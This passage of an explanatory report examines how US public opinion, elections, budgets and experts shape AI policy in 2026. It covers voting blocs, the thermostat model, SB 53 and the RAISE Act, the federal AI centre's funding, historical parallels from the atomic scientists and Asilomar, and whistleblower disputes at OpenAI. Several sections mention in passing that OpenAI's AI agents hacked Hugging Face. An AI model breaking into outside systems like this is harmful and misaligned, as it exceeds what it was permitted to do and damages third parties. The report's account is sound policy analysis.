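The most plausible conclusion is that AI had a small effect by feeding into other concerns, which is close to what Hashim and colleagues concluded before the vote. Given the size of the Democratic victory, a larger effect isn't needed to explain the results, though it remains possible.

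### When a small bloc decides a seat

Very few voters put AI first, but a small number of committed voters can still influence politics. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, says politics is about "stitching together intense voters". Hashim and colleagues compare AI with gun safety and abortion, which have rarely been top issues for most people but have committed single-issue supporters.

In a district where 300,000 people vote, 1,500 people are 0.5% of voters. If that many vote only on AI, and all switch from candidate B to candidate A because of A's position on it, A gains 1,500 votes and B loses 1,500. The margin changes by 3,000 votes, or one percentage point. If A wins by 151,000 to 149,000, these voters decided the seat, because B would otherwise have won by 150,500 to 149,500. If A wins by more than 3,000 votes, A would have won anyway.

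In general, the bloc changes the margin by

2s + t

where s is the number of people who switch from B to A and t is the number who would otherwise have stayed at home. (People who switch the other way count against it.) The effect depends heavily on what the 1,500 would have done if neither candidate had mentioned AI.

| Without the issue, the 1,500 would have | Change in A's margin | Largest winning margin the bloc could explain |
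|---|---|---|
| All voted for B | 3,000 votes | Just under 1 point |
| Split evenly between A and B | 1,500 votes | Just under 0.5 points |
| All stayed at home | 1,500 votes | Just under 0.5 points |
| Voted 80% for A and 20% for B | 600 votes | Just under 0.2 points |
| All voted for A | None | None |

The last two rows are probably the most realistic for 2026. Most opponents of data centres who voted for a Democrat would presumably have done so anyway, and most of the Republicans among them stayed with their party. Other voters, such as construction workers who want the jobs, can also vote the opposite way, and only the difference between the two groups affects the result.

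But 0.5% may be too low in some places. In the October NBC poll that Reason cites, 3% of voters called AI data centres the most important issue facing the country. That would be 9,000 people in the same district, who could change the margin by up to 18,000 votes if they all switched sides. To claim that it decided a particular seat, a campaign would need to show that the margin was small enough and that its supporters would otherwise have voted differently, and a list of winners doesn't show either.

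A voting bloc or political spending group may influence laws without ever having decided an election, if politicians fear that it could. White argues that much of the crypto industry's influence in Congress came from this fear, and that the industry's losses have weakened it. Hashim expects the same for Leading the Future.

### How much voters knew

Exit pollsters recorded voters' opinions about AI but did not test their knowledge of it. The remaining evidence is indirect and suggests that voters had more information to base their choices on in the local contests than in the congressional ones.

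In February, Blue Rose Research's *POLLING MEMO* (2026), written with Climate Power, reported that voters had generally heard of AI data centres but knew less about any being built near them. A local campaign would help close this gap but might present only one side. Monterey Park, California, voted for a ban on data centres in June after residents complained about noise, air pollution and electricity rates. *Governing* reports that the measure had no formal opposition, because the developer had withdrawn in March and stayed out of the campaign. Voters there may well have decided correctly about their own city, but they didn't hear the best case for the other side, which a deliberative poll would have given them.

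In focus groups, the pollster Brent Buchanan heard participants wonder whether data centres would expand surveillance and call them "soulless" places where nobody works. When he explained that data centres support services such as satellite navigation and Netflix, some replied that those already seemed to be working fine, and asked why more should be built. This was a reasonable reply, because they were asking what another data centre would add, while he had explained the value of the existing ones.

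Voting for AI safety was harder in congressional races, because voters had to find out each candidate's position and the groups with the most money were advertising about other things. Endorsements could also mislead voters who assumed that every candidate backed by Leading the Future opposed strict rules. Hashim and Irwin report that the network spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a congressman who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

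### Since the election

The quickest consequences concern data centres. Democrats with tough positions on data centres took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Technology shares fell as investors expected slower construction.

The new Congress meets in January 2027. Hashim expects it to pass a bill within months that sets strict safety standards and requires the most powerful models to be tested and approved. President Trump would have to sign the bill, or Congress would have to override his veto. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) lists other ideas that could now get serious consideration, including a national halt to new data centres, liability for harm caused by AI, a ban on superintelligence, and investigations of AI companies and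 their dealings with the White House. It also reports that Democrats agree on very little, and quotes one Democratic insider as saying, "There is no plan."

Neither list includes money for safety research, but some of the proposals could increase it indirectly. If the law required a government body to approve new models, that body would need money from Congress for staff and better tests, though Congress could order the tests without funding them. Liability could give companies a financial reason to do more safety research.

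The most concrete federal proposal for such money, the House bill on funding the federal AI centre, predates the election. Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

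## How public opinion reaches laws and budgets

Voters can influence laws and budgets between elections, because politicians who want to keep their jobs read polls and may change policy before voters punish them. Research on American policy suggests that this often happens on prominent issues, though political scientists disagree about whose opinions matter. On AI, two large states have passed safety laws of a kind that most people say they want, while Congress has kept the federal AI centre's small budget about the same since 2024.

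### The thermostat model

A thermostat turns the heating on when a room is colder than its setting and off when the room is warm enough. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, argued that the public reacts to government spending in much the same way. People ask for more when spending is below the level they want, and stop asking once it gets there. In symbols,

R = P* − P

where P* is the spending people want, P is actual spending and R is their relative preference, meaning how much more they want than they have. Hardly anyone has an exact figure in mind for P*. The model needs only some people to want more than others, so that the public has a midpoint.

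R can rise because people want more or because the government spends less:

ΔR = ΔP* − ΔP

For opinion to control the budget, the government also has to respond to R. The simplest assumption is that each new budget closes a fixed share of the gap. Suppose the government spends $20 million a year on AI safety research, people want it to spend $100 million, and each budget closes half of the gap that voters see. In the third year, an accident raises the amount people want to $140 million.

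| Year | Spending people want | Spending at the start | Gap (R) | Spending after the new budget | The same, if voters think it is still $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | $20 million | $80 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| 2 | $100 million | $60 million | $40 million | $80 million | $100 million |
| 3 | $140 million | $80 million | $60 million | $110 million | $160 million |

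When voters notice spending, their demand for more falls from $80 million to $40 million after the first increase. It rises again in the third year because the accident raised the budget they want by more than the government had just added.

In the last column, voters don't notice what the government spends, so they keep demanding more, and by the third year it is spending $20 million more than they want. The government could also cut the programme without hearing a complaint. Wlezien points out that politicians have little incentive to follow public preferences if people don't notice what the government does.

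### Which spending people notice

To test the model, Wlezien used annual surveys that asked Americans whether the government was spending too much, too little or about the right amount in various areas. Subtracting the "too much" percentage from the "too little" percentage gives net support for more spending. Between 1977 and 1991, each extra 1% that Congress gave to defence reduced net support for more defence spending by about 2.7 percentage points, after accounting for how much people disliked the Soviet Union. This result rests on only 15 years of data, but it barely changed when Wlezien left out the two years with the largest increases.

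People reacted much less to social spending. An extra 1% across education, health, welfare, cities and the environment reduced net support by only about 0.18 points. People mostly reacted to the total. For example, giving more to education alone had no clear effect on support for education spending. Wlezien suggests that few people heard about changes to individual social programmes, but many heard that President Reagan had cut "social programs".

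The model worked less well for crime, foreign aid and space exploration. It would probably work less well for AI safety research too, since that field is newer and much smaller than any of these, and Americans have misjudged even the foreign aid budget for decades.

Even on defence, the government followed opinion only partly. Support for more defence spending drifted up through the 1970s and down through the 1980s. These swings would have been much shorter if Congress had quickly adjusted spending to what people wanted. When fear of the Soviet Union made Americans want more defence spending, their support for social spending fell. A war could similarly reduce demand for AI safety research without changing anyone's opinion of AI.

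Some evidence suggests that people judge AI rules relative to the rules they think they already have. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed a June 2023 survey of 1,506 people in Germany. Support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on whether people thought the European Union's planned regulation was adequate. Some of this link comes from overlap between the questions, because someone who calls a regulation "not strict enough" has almost said that they want more rules. A better test would follow the same people until after the rules took effect. If the thermostat model is right, demand for more regulation should then fall, even among people who are as worried about AI as before.

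### Whose opinions count

Page and Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, compared changes in American opinion and policy from 1935 to 1979. The two often moved in the same direction, especially when the change in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was salient. This doesn't prove that voters caused the policy changes, because a politician can persuade the public of a policy before adopting it, and an event such as a war can change both opinion and policy.

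In 2014 Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published a much more pessimistic result. They took 1,779 survey questions about proposed policies from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether the government adopted each policy within four years. They then estimated how strongly adoption depended on the views of people with middle incomes, people at the 90th percentile of income, and interest groups. A higher number in the table means a stronger link.

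| | Each group on its own | All three together |
|---|---|---|
| Middle-income people | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| High-income people | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Middle-income opinion seems to matter a lot when considered alone, but its effect almost disappears once the model includes the opinions of affluent citizens and the positions of interest groups. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens had little or no independent influence and got what they wanted mainly when richer people wanted it too. Some newspapers reported that the United States was an oligarchy, but Gilens and Page did not use that word for their finding.

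The main difficulty is that the two income groups wanted nearly the same things. Their views had a correlation of 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for survey error, which makes the groups' effects on policy hard to separate statistically. Bashir (2015) tested how much this matters by generating artificial data in which middle-income people had a known influence, then applying a similar method. When their true influence was about 0.4, more than half that of the rich, the method estimated it as essentially zero in over 20% of trials. The published estimate of 0.03 is therefore weak evidence that ordinary people have no influence, but it isn't evidence that they have a lot, because a true value of 0.03 would produce that estimate more often than 0.4 would.

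Another approach is to look only at the policies on which the groups disagreed. In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that majorities of rich and middle-income people agreed on 89.6% of the 1,779 questions, leaving 185 on which they disagreed.

| | Proposals | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| The middle in favour, the rich against | 78 | 20 (26%) |
| The rich in favour, the middle against | 107 | 40 (37%) |

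If a blocked proposal counts as a win for the side that opposed it, the rich won 98 times (53%) and the middle 87 times (47%). These totals understate the advantage of the rich, because most proposals fail whoever supports them and the middle was more often the side opposing change. If the government had adopted 32% of proposals whichever group supported them, the middle would have won about 98 times and the rich about 87. The rich therefore had an advantage, although a much smaller one than the figures of 0.76 and 0.03 suggest.

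Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, found that even where the middle class and the affluent differed in their levels of support, policy ended up about where it would have been if politicians had represented the middle class and ignored the affluent. Elkjær and Klitgaard, in *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness*, reviewed 1,163 estimates from 25 studies, which together suggest that policy reflects the preferences of the rich better than those of others, though the results vary considerably between studies and statistical models.

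Researchers still disagree about whether middle-income voters have influence of their own or usually get their way because richer people agree with them. This matters less for AI than it might seem, because someone at the 90th percentile of income is more likely to be a well-paid professional than a billionaire who funds a super PAC. The division between the public and the industry may be more important for AI. Bashir does not deny that business groups have advantages, but notes that in the original study they had more influence than mass-membership groups mainly because there were more of them. Each business group had roughly as much influence as each mass-membership group.

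According to Bashir, the same data show that when at least 80% of middle-income people wanted a change, the government made it within four years only 47% of the time, compared with 52% for the rich. In one poll, 86% wanted an off switch for powerful AI systems. If AI resembles these older issues, the government has roughly even odds of adopting that policy by 2030.

### Limited attention

Governments can deal with only a few problems at a time, so a majority can support action on an issue for years before anyone acts. Anthony Downs described in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) how public attention to a problem tends to rise and fall.

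1. The problem exists, but mostly only specialists care about it.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, and people are confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
3. People realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to pay.
4. They lose interest or become discouraged, and another issue takes over.
5. The problem gets only occasional attention, but the institutions and programmes created during the alarm often survive.

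The last stage matters most for research funding, because an institute founded during a brief period of alarm can keep spending money after voters have stopped thinking about the issue. Britain's AI Security Institute began in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, and has outlasted the government that created it.

AI fits the cycle less well in other ways. Americans' concern has stayed high since 2023, perhaps because new systems and incidents keep arriving. Downs expected attention to fade when most people don't suffer from a problem themselves, but if AI puts many people out of work, they will be aware of the problem even without news coverage.

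John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), explained why attention sometimes produces a law and sometimes doesn't. He thought three things develop fairly independently: problems that officials recognise, proposals that specialists have worked out, and political conditions such as the public mood or a change of government. When all three come together, a "policy window" opens. It may close within months, so people who already have a proposal have a large advantage over those who start writing one when the crisis begins.

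Such a window seemed to be opening in autumn 2026. AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, company leaders were asking for legislation, and the midterms were close. There were also plenty of proposals. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes several, including a bill for a federal agency that would set standards and have an "emergency switch" to shut models down, a framework for constant oversight of the most advanced models, and a public jobs programme for people who lose work to AI. Hashim and Irwin expected none to pass in 2026, partly because Democrats would need some Republican votes.

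Proposals for research money were less ready. Jay Obernolte had withdrawn his $100 million proposal for the federal AI centre because nobody knew how much the centre needed. If Kingdon is right, a campaigner who wants more research might achieve more by working out that figure than by making an already worried public more worried.

### What local officials want

Policymakers are also members of the public, so their opinions may change for the same reasons. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, cities and townships in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys.

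| Officials who thought the government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

Republican support rose by 25 points, from a minority to a clear majority, which halved the gap between the parties. The share of officials who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative also rose, from 35% to 55%.

ChatGPT and the debate it set off are the obvious explanation, although Hatz and colleagues say they cannot rule out other influences. The survey doesn't show whether officials were responding to voters. Public concern rose over the same period, but officials and voters were reading the same news, so both could have changed their minds without either affecting the other.

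Officials may not have been ready to act on their views. Only 30% felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought it unlikely that they would have to make any in the next few years. Policies with majority support included stricter data privacy rules (80%), retraining for workers (76%) and rules to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair (72%). These are mostly requirements a government can place on companies, or services for people who lose their jobs, so we can infer little from them about whether officials would pay for research.

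Local officials can influence state laws, and some later run for higher office, but they don't control national policy. Two-thirds of the Republicans in the 2023 survey wanted regulation, but a Republican president was still resisting it three years later.

### AI laws compared with opinion

California enacted a major AI safety law on its second attempt. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm and let the state sue those that did not. A year later he signed SB 53, which makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns.

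A change in opinion probably doesn't explain the different outcomes. Pew Research Center found that 51% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in August 2024 and 50% in June 2025. The bills' content and supporters had changed much more. SB 53 required less of companies and drew on the recommendations of an expert group that Newsom had convened, and Anthropic endorsed it.

New York's RAISE Act, which Alex Bores co-wrote, also became milder before it became law. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law, including a cut in the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Judged by a poll on whether the state should regulate AI, either version would count as a victory for public opinion, but companies and legislators were fighting over the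 difference between them. Public support may have helped make some kind of law likely while having little effect on how strict it was.

Attempts to override state AI laws have gone badly in Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Governors of both parties had opposed the ban, so senators may have been protecting their states' powers as much as following voters. In December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The FRONTIER Act, a bill by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would also override some state rules, and Hashim and Irwin report that many Democrats reject it for this reason. Supporters of a single national standard reply that no federal law will pass without one. The two sides could block each other even if most voters want some federal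 law and don't much care whether it overrides state laws.

The clearest conflict between opinion and policy came in September 2026. The leaders of all the major AI companies had called for slower development and urgent federal legislation, and Trump responded by calling the campaign against AI and data centres "a SICK conspiracy". Hashim and colleagues argue that his response was bad politics as well as bad policy, and cite a poll in which 60% of voters thought AI executives were "telling the truth about real dangers". Trump's critics may be too confident that this would hurt him politically, given how few people were basing their vote on AI. He also cannot run for president again, so he has less reason than most politicians to fear the next election.

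Republicans who did face voters behaved differently. Senator Susan Collins called for a balance between AI's promise and its risks, and the Senate candidate Mike Rogers said that "we must slow down development of AI". In Colorado, a political committee that Trump had funded attacked a Democrat for supporting data centres. This is consistent with politicians responding to opinion mainly when they could lose votes by ignoring it.

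The White House then shifted its position slightly. Hashim and Irwin report that by 9 October it had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the Republican chair of the House energy and commerce committee had said he supported a kill switch for AI models that "go rogue". The timing is consistent with a response to public pressure, but the companies' warnings and the recent hacks could also have prompted these steps. A task force can satisfy some critics without committing the government to any rule or spending.

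### The federal AI centre's budget

The table compares Congress's research funding for the federal AI centre over several years with the share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI. The centre began as the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration announced in November 2023.

| Fiscal year | Congress's funding for the centre | More concerned than excited | Recent events |
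|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Up to $10 million | 52% (August 2023) | ChatGPT's release and the founding of the institute |
| 2025 | No new figure; Congress mostly extended 2024 levels | 51% (August 2024) | Trump's return to office |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million | 50% (June 2025) | The administration removed "safety" from the institute's name |

Concern had risen from 38% in December 2022 to 52% the following August, before Congress first gave the institute money. Since then neither concern nor the funding has moved much. This pattern is consistent with a government that responds to changes in concern and with one that ignores public opinion, and three budgets are too few to tell which explanation is right. Pew's question also measures how people feel about AI, whereas the thermostat model depends on whether they think the centre gets too little money, which they can judge only if they know it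 exists.

The change of president after the 2024 election led to a new name and mission for the centre, although public opinion had stayed the same and hardly anyone can have voted with the centre in mind.

Events have not clearly increased its budget either. The House science committee approved the bill for a larger budget a month before the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack can't have prompted the approval. Congress had still not passed the bill by the November elections. Britain, by contrast, announced an extra £120 million for its institute in October. Part of the reason for the difference is that a British government with a majority in Parliament can usually get its spending approved, whereas in the United States the House, the Senate and the president normally all have to agree.

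### Why research money may respond less than rules

The centre's $10 million is about 0.5% of the $1.85 billion that Congress gave its parent agency for 2026. A voter would have to look for it in a document that accompanies a spending bill. People can see a data centre from the road, and a law that makes companies report accidents produces news whenever a company reports one. Politicians can also point to a new rule at the next election, while a research grant may take five years to produce anything. Even if the research helps to prevent a disaster, nobody will see that it did.

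Wlezien's results on social spending suggest that people may notice only the total for a broad area. If so, news that the government is spending $5 billion on AI in science could make them think it already spends plenty on AI, and so reduce demand for safety research, which gets almost none of that money. A survey could test this by telling a random third of respondents about the $5 billion, another third about the centre's $10 million and the rest nothing, then asking everyone whether the government spends too little on making AI safe. If the first group were the least likely to say "too little", then large programmes to promote AI would be weakening support for safety research.

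Obscurity can also help a research programme. Few lobbyists will fight over $10 million, and legislators can double it without raising taxes or explaining themselves to voters. The science committee voted unanimously for the centre in a year when the parties could not agree on an AI law. A few well-placed legislators, staff members and scientific advisers can raise or cut this budget with little public notice, and may therefore have more effect on it than a large change in public opinion.

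## What scientists and engineers do in public decisions on technology

Scientists and engineers try to influence decisions on technology by advising officials, campaigning, setting rules for their own work and refusing to do some of it, with mixed success. In 1945 some of the physicists who built the atomic bomb tried and failed to stop the United States from using it on cities without warning. A year later they helped put atomic energy under civilian control. Their expertise is a strong reason to listen to them on what a technology can do, but a much weaker reason to let them decide which problems deserve public money.

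### Four roles for experts

The political scientist Roger Pielke, in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, describes four roles that experts can take.

- **Pure scientists** do research and stay out of policy. A mathematician who studies why neural networks learn so well, and never comments on AI law, comes close. Pielke doubts that the role really exists, because funders expect research to be useful.
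- **Science arbiters** answer factual questions for a decision maker. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate.
- **Issue advocates** try to narrow the choice, often to one option. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, two former OpenAI employees, wrote to the sponsor of California's SB 1047 that OpenAI's complaints about the bill "do not seem in good faith", as Fortune (2024) reported.
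- **Honest brokers** clarify or widen the choice. Pielke compares them to a travel website, which shows people where they could go but not where they should. The *International AI Safety Report* is the nearest example in AI, since its contributors review ways to manage risks without telling governments which to adopt.

The choice between advocate and broker depends partly on a person's view of democracy. According to a review in American Scientist, advocates see themselves as one of many competing interests, while brokers think experts should inform decision makers of their options.

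Pielke accepts advocacy as a normal part of democracy but objects to "stealth" advocacy, in which experts present their own preferences as scientific findings. He has accused the UN's climate panel of it, according to *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?* in Issues in Science and Technology. AI researchers could easily do this by accident. For example, they might report that a model completed half of their hacking tests, which is a finding, and then conclude that it is too dangerous to release, which also depends on how much danger is acceptable and what people would gain from the model.

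One person can also take several roles. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and also argued at the Munk debate that AI is an existential threat. Pielke thinks committees make better brokers than individuals because everybody has biases. Having about 100 contributors gives the report some protection against its chair's views, though the choice of contributors could also introduce bias.

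### Facts and priorities

Governments often have to act before scientists agree. Collins and Evans (2002) described the resulting dilemma in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*. Technical decisions may stall if everyone takes part, but the public may rebel if only experts do.

Sociologists had already shown that people without qualifications can know things that scientists don't. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, British government scientists badly underestimated how long radioactive caesium would remain in sheep in Cumbria, in northern England. They had relied on data from a different type of soil and paid little attention to farmers who knew the land. But counting these farmers as experts makes it hard to decide who isn't one.

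Collins and Evans divide each decision into a technical and a political part. They give a special say on the technical part only to people with specialist knowledge or experience, whether or not they have a degree. Everybody has rights in the political part, where scientists count as ordinary citizens, as they do on technical questions outside their own specialism. Collins and Evans also say that scientists slightly outside a field are often more certain about it than those inside, because the outsiders hear a simplified account.

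This is stricter than the usual appeal to "AI experts". Someone who designs image-recognition software has no special authority on whether a future system would deceive its developers. A harder problem is that it is unclear who the specialists on that question are, because nobody has experience of AI far more capable than people.

Sheila Jasanoff (2003), in *Technologies of Humility*, argued for wider participation in decisions on technology. She thought calculations of risk cannot settle whether a technology's aims are good, who should bear its dangers or how people should live with uncertainty. She wanted governments to examine how people frame a problem, who is vulnerable, how benefits and harms are distributed, and how society can learn from experience. In AI, technical research looks essential if the problem is how to build superintelligence safely, but research on how countries could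 verify a ban may look better if the problem is whether to build it at all.

The two sides disagree about whether facts and values can be separated. In *No funeral bells*, Jasanoff and Simmet (2017) argue that knowledge and norms develop together in politics. Collins et al. (2017) argue that treating science as something to democratise invites the scepticism about experts that now dominates political debate. Collins, Weinel and Evans (2010), writing about what they call "technological populism" in *The politics and policy of the Third Wave*, had recommended asking and answering as many technical questions as is reasonable. Jasanoff thinks insisting on the superior authority of science will not restore trust, but including dissenting voices when framing the questions might.

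Under both positions, experts would not make the final choice about a research budget alone. Suppose $5 million could pay for either of two programmes. One would cut the chance of a disaster that kills a million people from 1% to 0.99%, which saves 100 lives on average. The other would almost certainly save 80 cancer patients. Specialists can estimate both effects, although nobody has a track record of estimating the first. But they cannot determine from their training whether to prefer a tiny chance of saving a million people to a near-certainty of saving 80.

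### The atomic scientists

By June 1945 Germany had surrendered, and some of the scientists working on the atomic bomb in Chicago wanted to avoid a surprise attack on Japan. A committee of seven, led by James Franck, proposed in a secret report that the United States first demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place. The committee warned that a surprise attack would set off an arms race.

The government also consulted four more senior scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi. On 16 June they replied that they could not suggest a demonstration likely to end the war. They added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in solving the political, social and military problems of atomic power. Collins and Evans made a similar argument 57 years later.

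In July Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless the surrender terms had been made public in detail and Japan had refused them. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, did not send the petition to the Secretary of War's office until 1 August, five days before the United States bombed Hiroshima, and Truman probably never saw it.

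The scientists themselves disagreed. On 12 July their laboratory polled 150 of them on what to do with the bomb.

| Option | Share |
|---|---|
| Use it in the way most effective militarily | 15% |
| Give a "military demonstration" in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 46% |
| Demonstrate it in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then offer another chance to surrender | 26% |
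| Demonstrate it publicly but do not use it in the war | 11% |
| Keep it secret and do not use it in the war | 2% |

The most popular answer was ambiguous because a "military demonstration" could mean bombing an empty harbour or a city. Truman's advisers could have read the poll as support for either side.

The advice may have failed because it was private, or because an official committee had recommended using the bomb ten days before Franck's report and the government was trying to end a war. Private advice had worked for Szilard in 1939, when he drafted a letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that led President Roosevelt to set up a committee on uranium. The committee approved $6,000 for experiments. In the petition, however, Szilard was asking the government to hold back from using a weapon rather than suggesting a possible new one.

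After the war the scientists could speak openly. In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill to let serving military officers run a new atomic energy agency and to impose harsh penalties for breaking secrecy. Scientists formed associations, briefed members of Congress and journalists, and gave public talks against the bill. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill with stronger civilian control, and Truman signed an amended version, the Atomic Energy Act, on 1 August 1946.

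This is the best case for public lobbying, but the scientists had powerful allies. Truman's own advisers disliked the first bill, and he came to support civilian control. Churches, unions and women's groups campaigned for it too, and many Americans were wary of military power in peacetime. The scientists also won less than they wanted. The act kept strict secrecy and gave the armed forces a formal liaison with the new commission, which later produced thousands of nuclear weapons. The act also directed the commission to support research, including research on protecting health, so safety research got public money as a small part of a programme to develop the technology.

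### Asilomar

Biologists have tried to regulate their own research. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked researchers to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because the experiments might create dangerous microbes. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the danger. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for the research it funded in June 1976, and began to relax them within three years as the danger came to seem smaller.

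Conditions in this case were unusually good for self-regulation. Relatively few laboratories could do the work, hardly any companies had products to protect, and NIH could withhold grants from researchers who broke the rules. Biologists also feared that Congress would impose something stricter. The experiments may never have been very dangerous, so the lack of a disaster does not show that the guidelines prevented one.

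The scientists at Asilomar also chose what to discuss, and they largely left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some experiments at local universities and appointed a panel of residents who did not work in the field. After months of study, the panel recommended letting the research go ahead with a few precautions beyond the scientists' rules. One city is not much evidence of how informed residents decide in general.

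AI companies tried a pause of their own in September 2026. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development and promised outside evaluators access to the company's systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he would match the commitment. Within about a week, four customers filed a proposed class action alleging that several companies had broken competition law by coordinating a slowdown. OpenAI nevertheless paused training of its most capable models later that month. The biologists of 1974 were not competing to sell a product, and a public agency funded much of their work, whereas no agency could end the AI companies' research by withholding a grant.

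### Engineers' duties to the public

Engineers usually work for employers who can dismiss them. The code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers requires them to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". If an employer overrules them in a way that endangers life or property, they must notify the employer and any other appropriate authority. State boards have similar rules, and an engineer who breaks them can lose the licence needed for some kinds of work, such as approving the plans for a bridge.

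Most AI developers have no professional licence that could be revoked. American states generally do not require one to write software, and many exempt engineers who work on their employer's own products. A national licensing exam for software engineers attracted only 81 candidates in its first five sittings, and the organisers ended it in 2019. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, has a code that puts the public good first, but it can do little more than expel members who break it. Licensing would also be hard to apply to advanced AI because developers still disagree about what a safe system would be, whereas civil engineers can check a bridge against an accepted safety standard.

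Collective protest can give employees more power than a code of ethics does. In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About a dozen employees resigned. In June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

The employees' protest was probably an important cause of Google's departure from Maven, since the company wanted to keep scarce AI engineers. But the contract was small for Google and the publicity was bad, so it may have been glad to leave. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, and Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025, less than seven years after making it.

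### Protection for whistleblowers

Individual employees who want to warn the public have often had little legal protection. In 2024 Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind objected in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws protect only people who report illegal acts, and that many of the dangers they feared were not yet illegal.

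California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. It protects warnings about catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An employee who foresaw an attack like the one on Hugging Face might have struggled to show that it would be so destructive. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed which employees the law covers.

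A bill by Senator Chuck Grassley would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger, even one that breaks no law. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues, who favour strong protections, consider Grassley's bill the best proposal so far but want Congress to close several gaps in it.

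Other employees have resigned. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four senior people who publicly quit OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within about a week that February. People who resign can speak more freely, but they lose access to the systems they are worried about.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff members: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

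OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations of its information-handling policies. It said publicly that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It did not publish the details.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni responded in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied leaking a story about the company's models to the press, and each answered a different accusation.

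- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR. He said the company told him orally that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, which was his job.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. She said that she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.
- Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI models easy to monitor. He said that he removed sensitive details before sharing material and kept his managers informed.

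Later reports focused on private messages. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had exchanged disappearing Signal messages with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that the company suspected a leak of model designs. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI. Disappearing messages make it harder for either side to prove its case.

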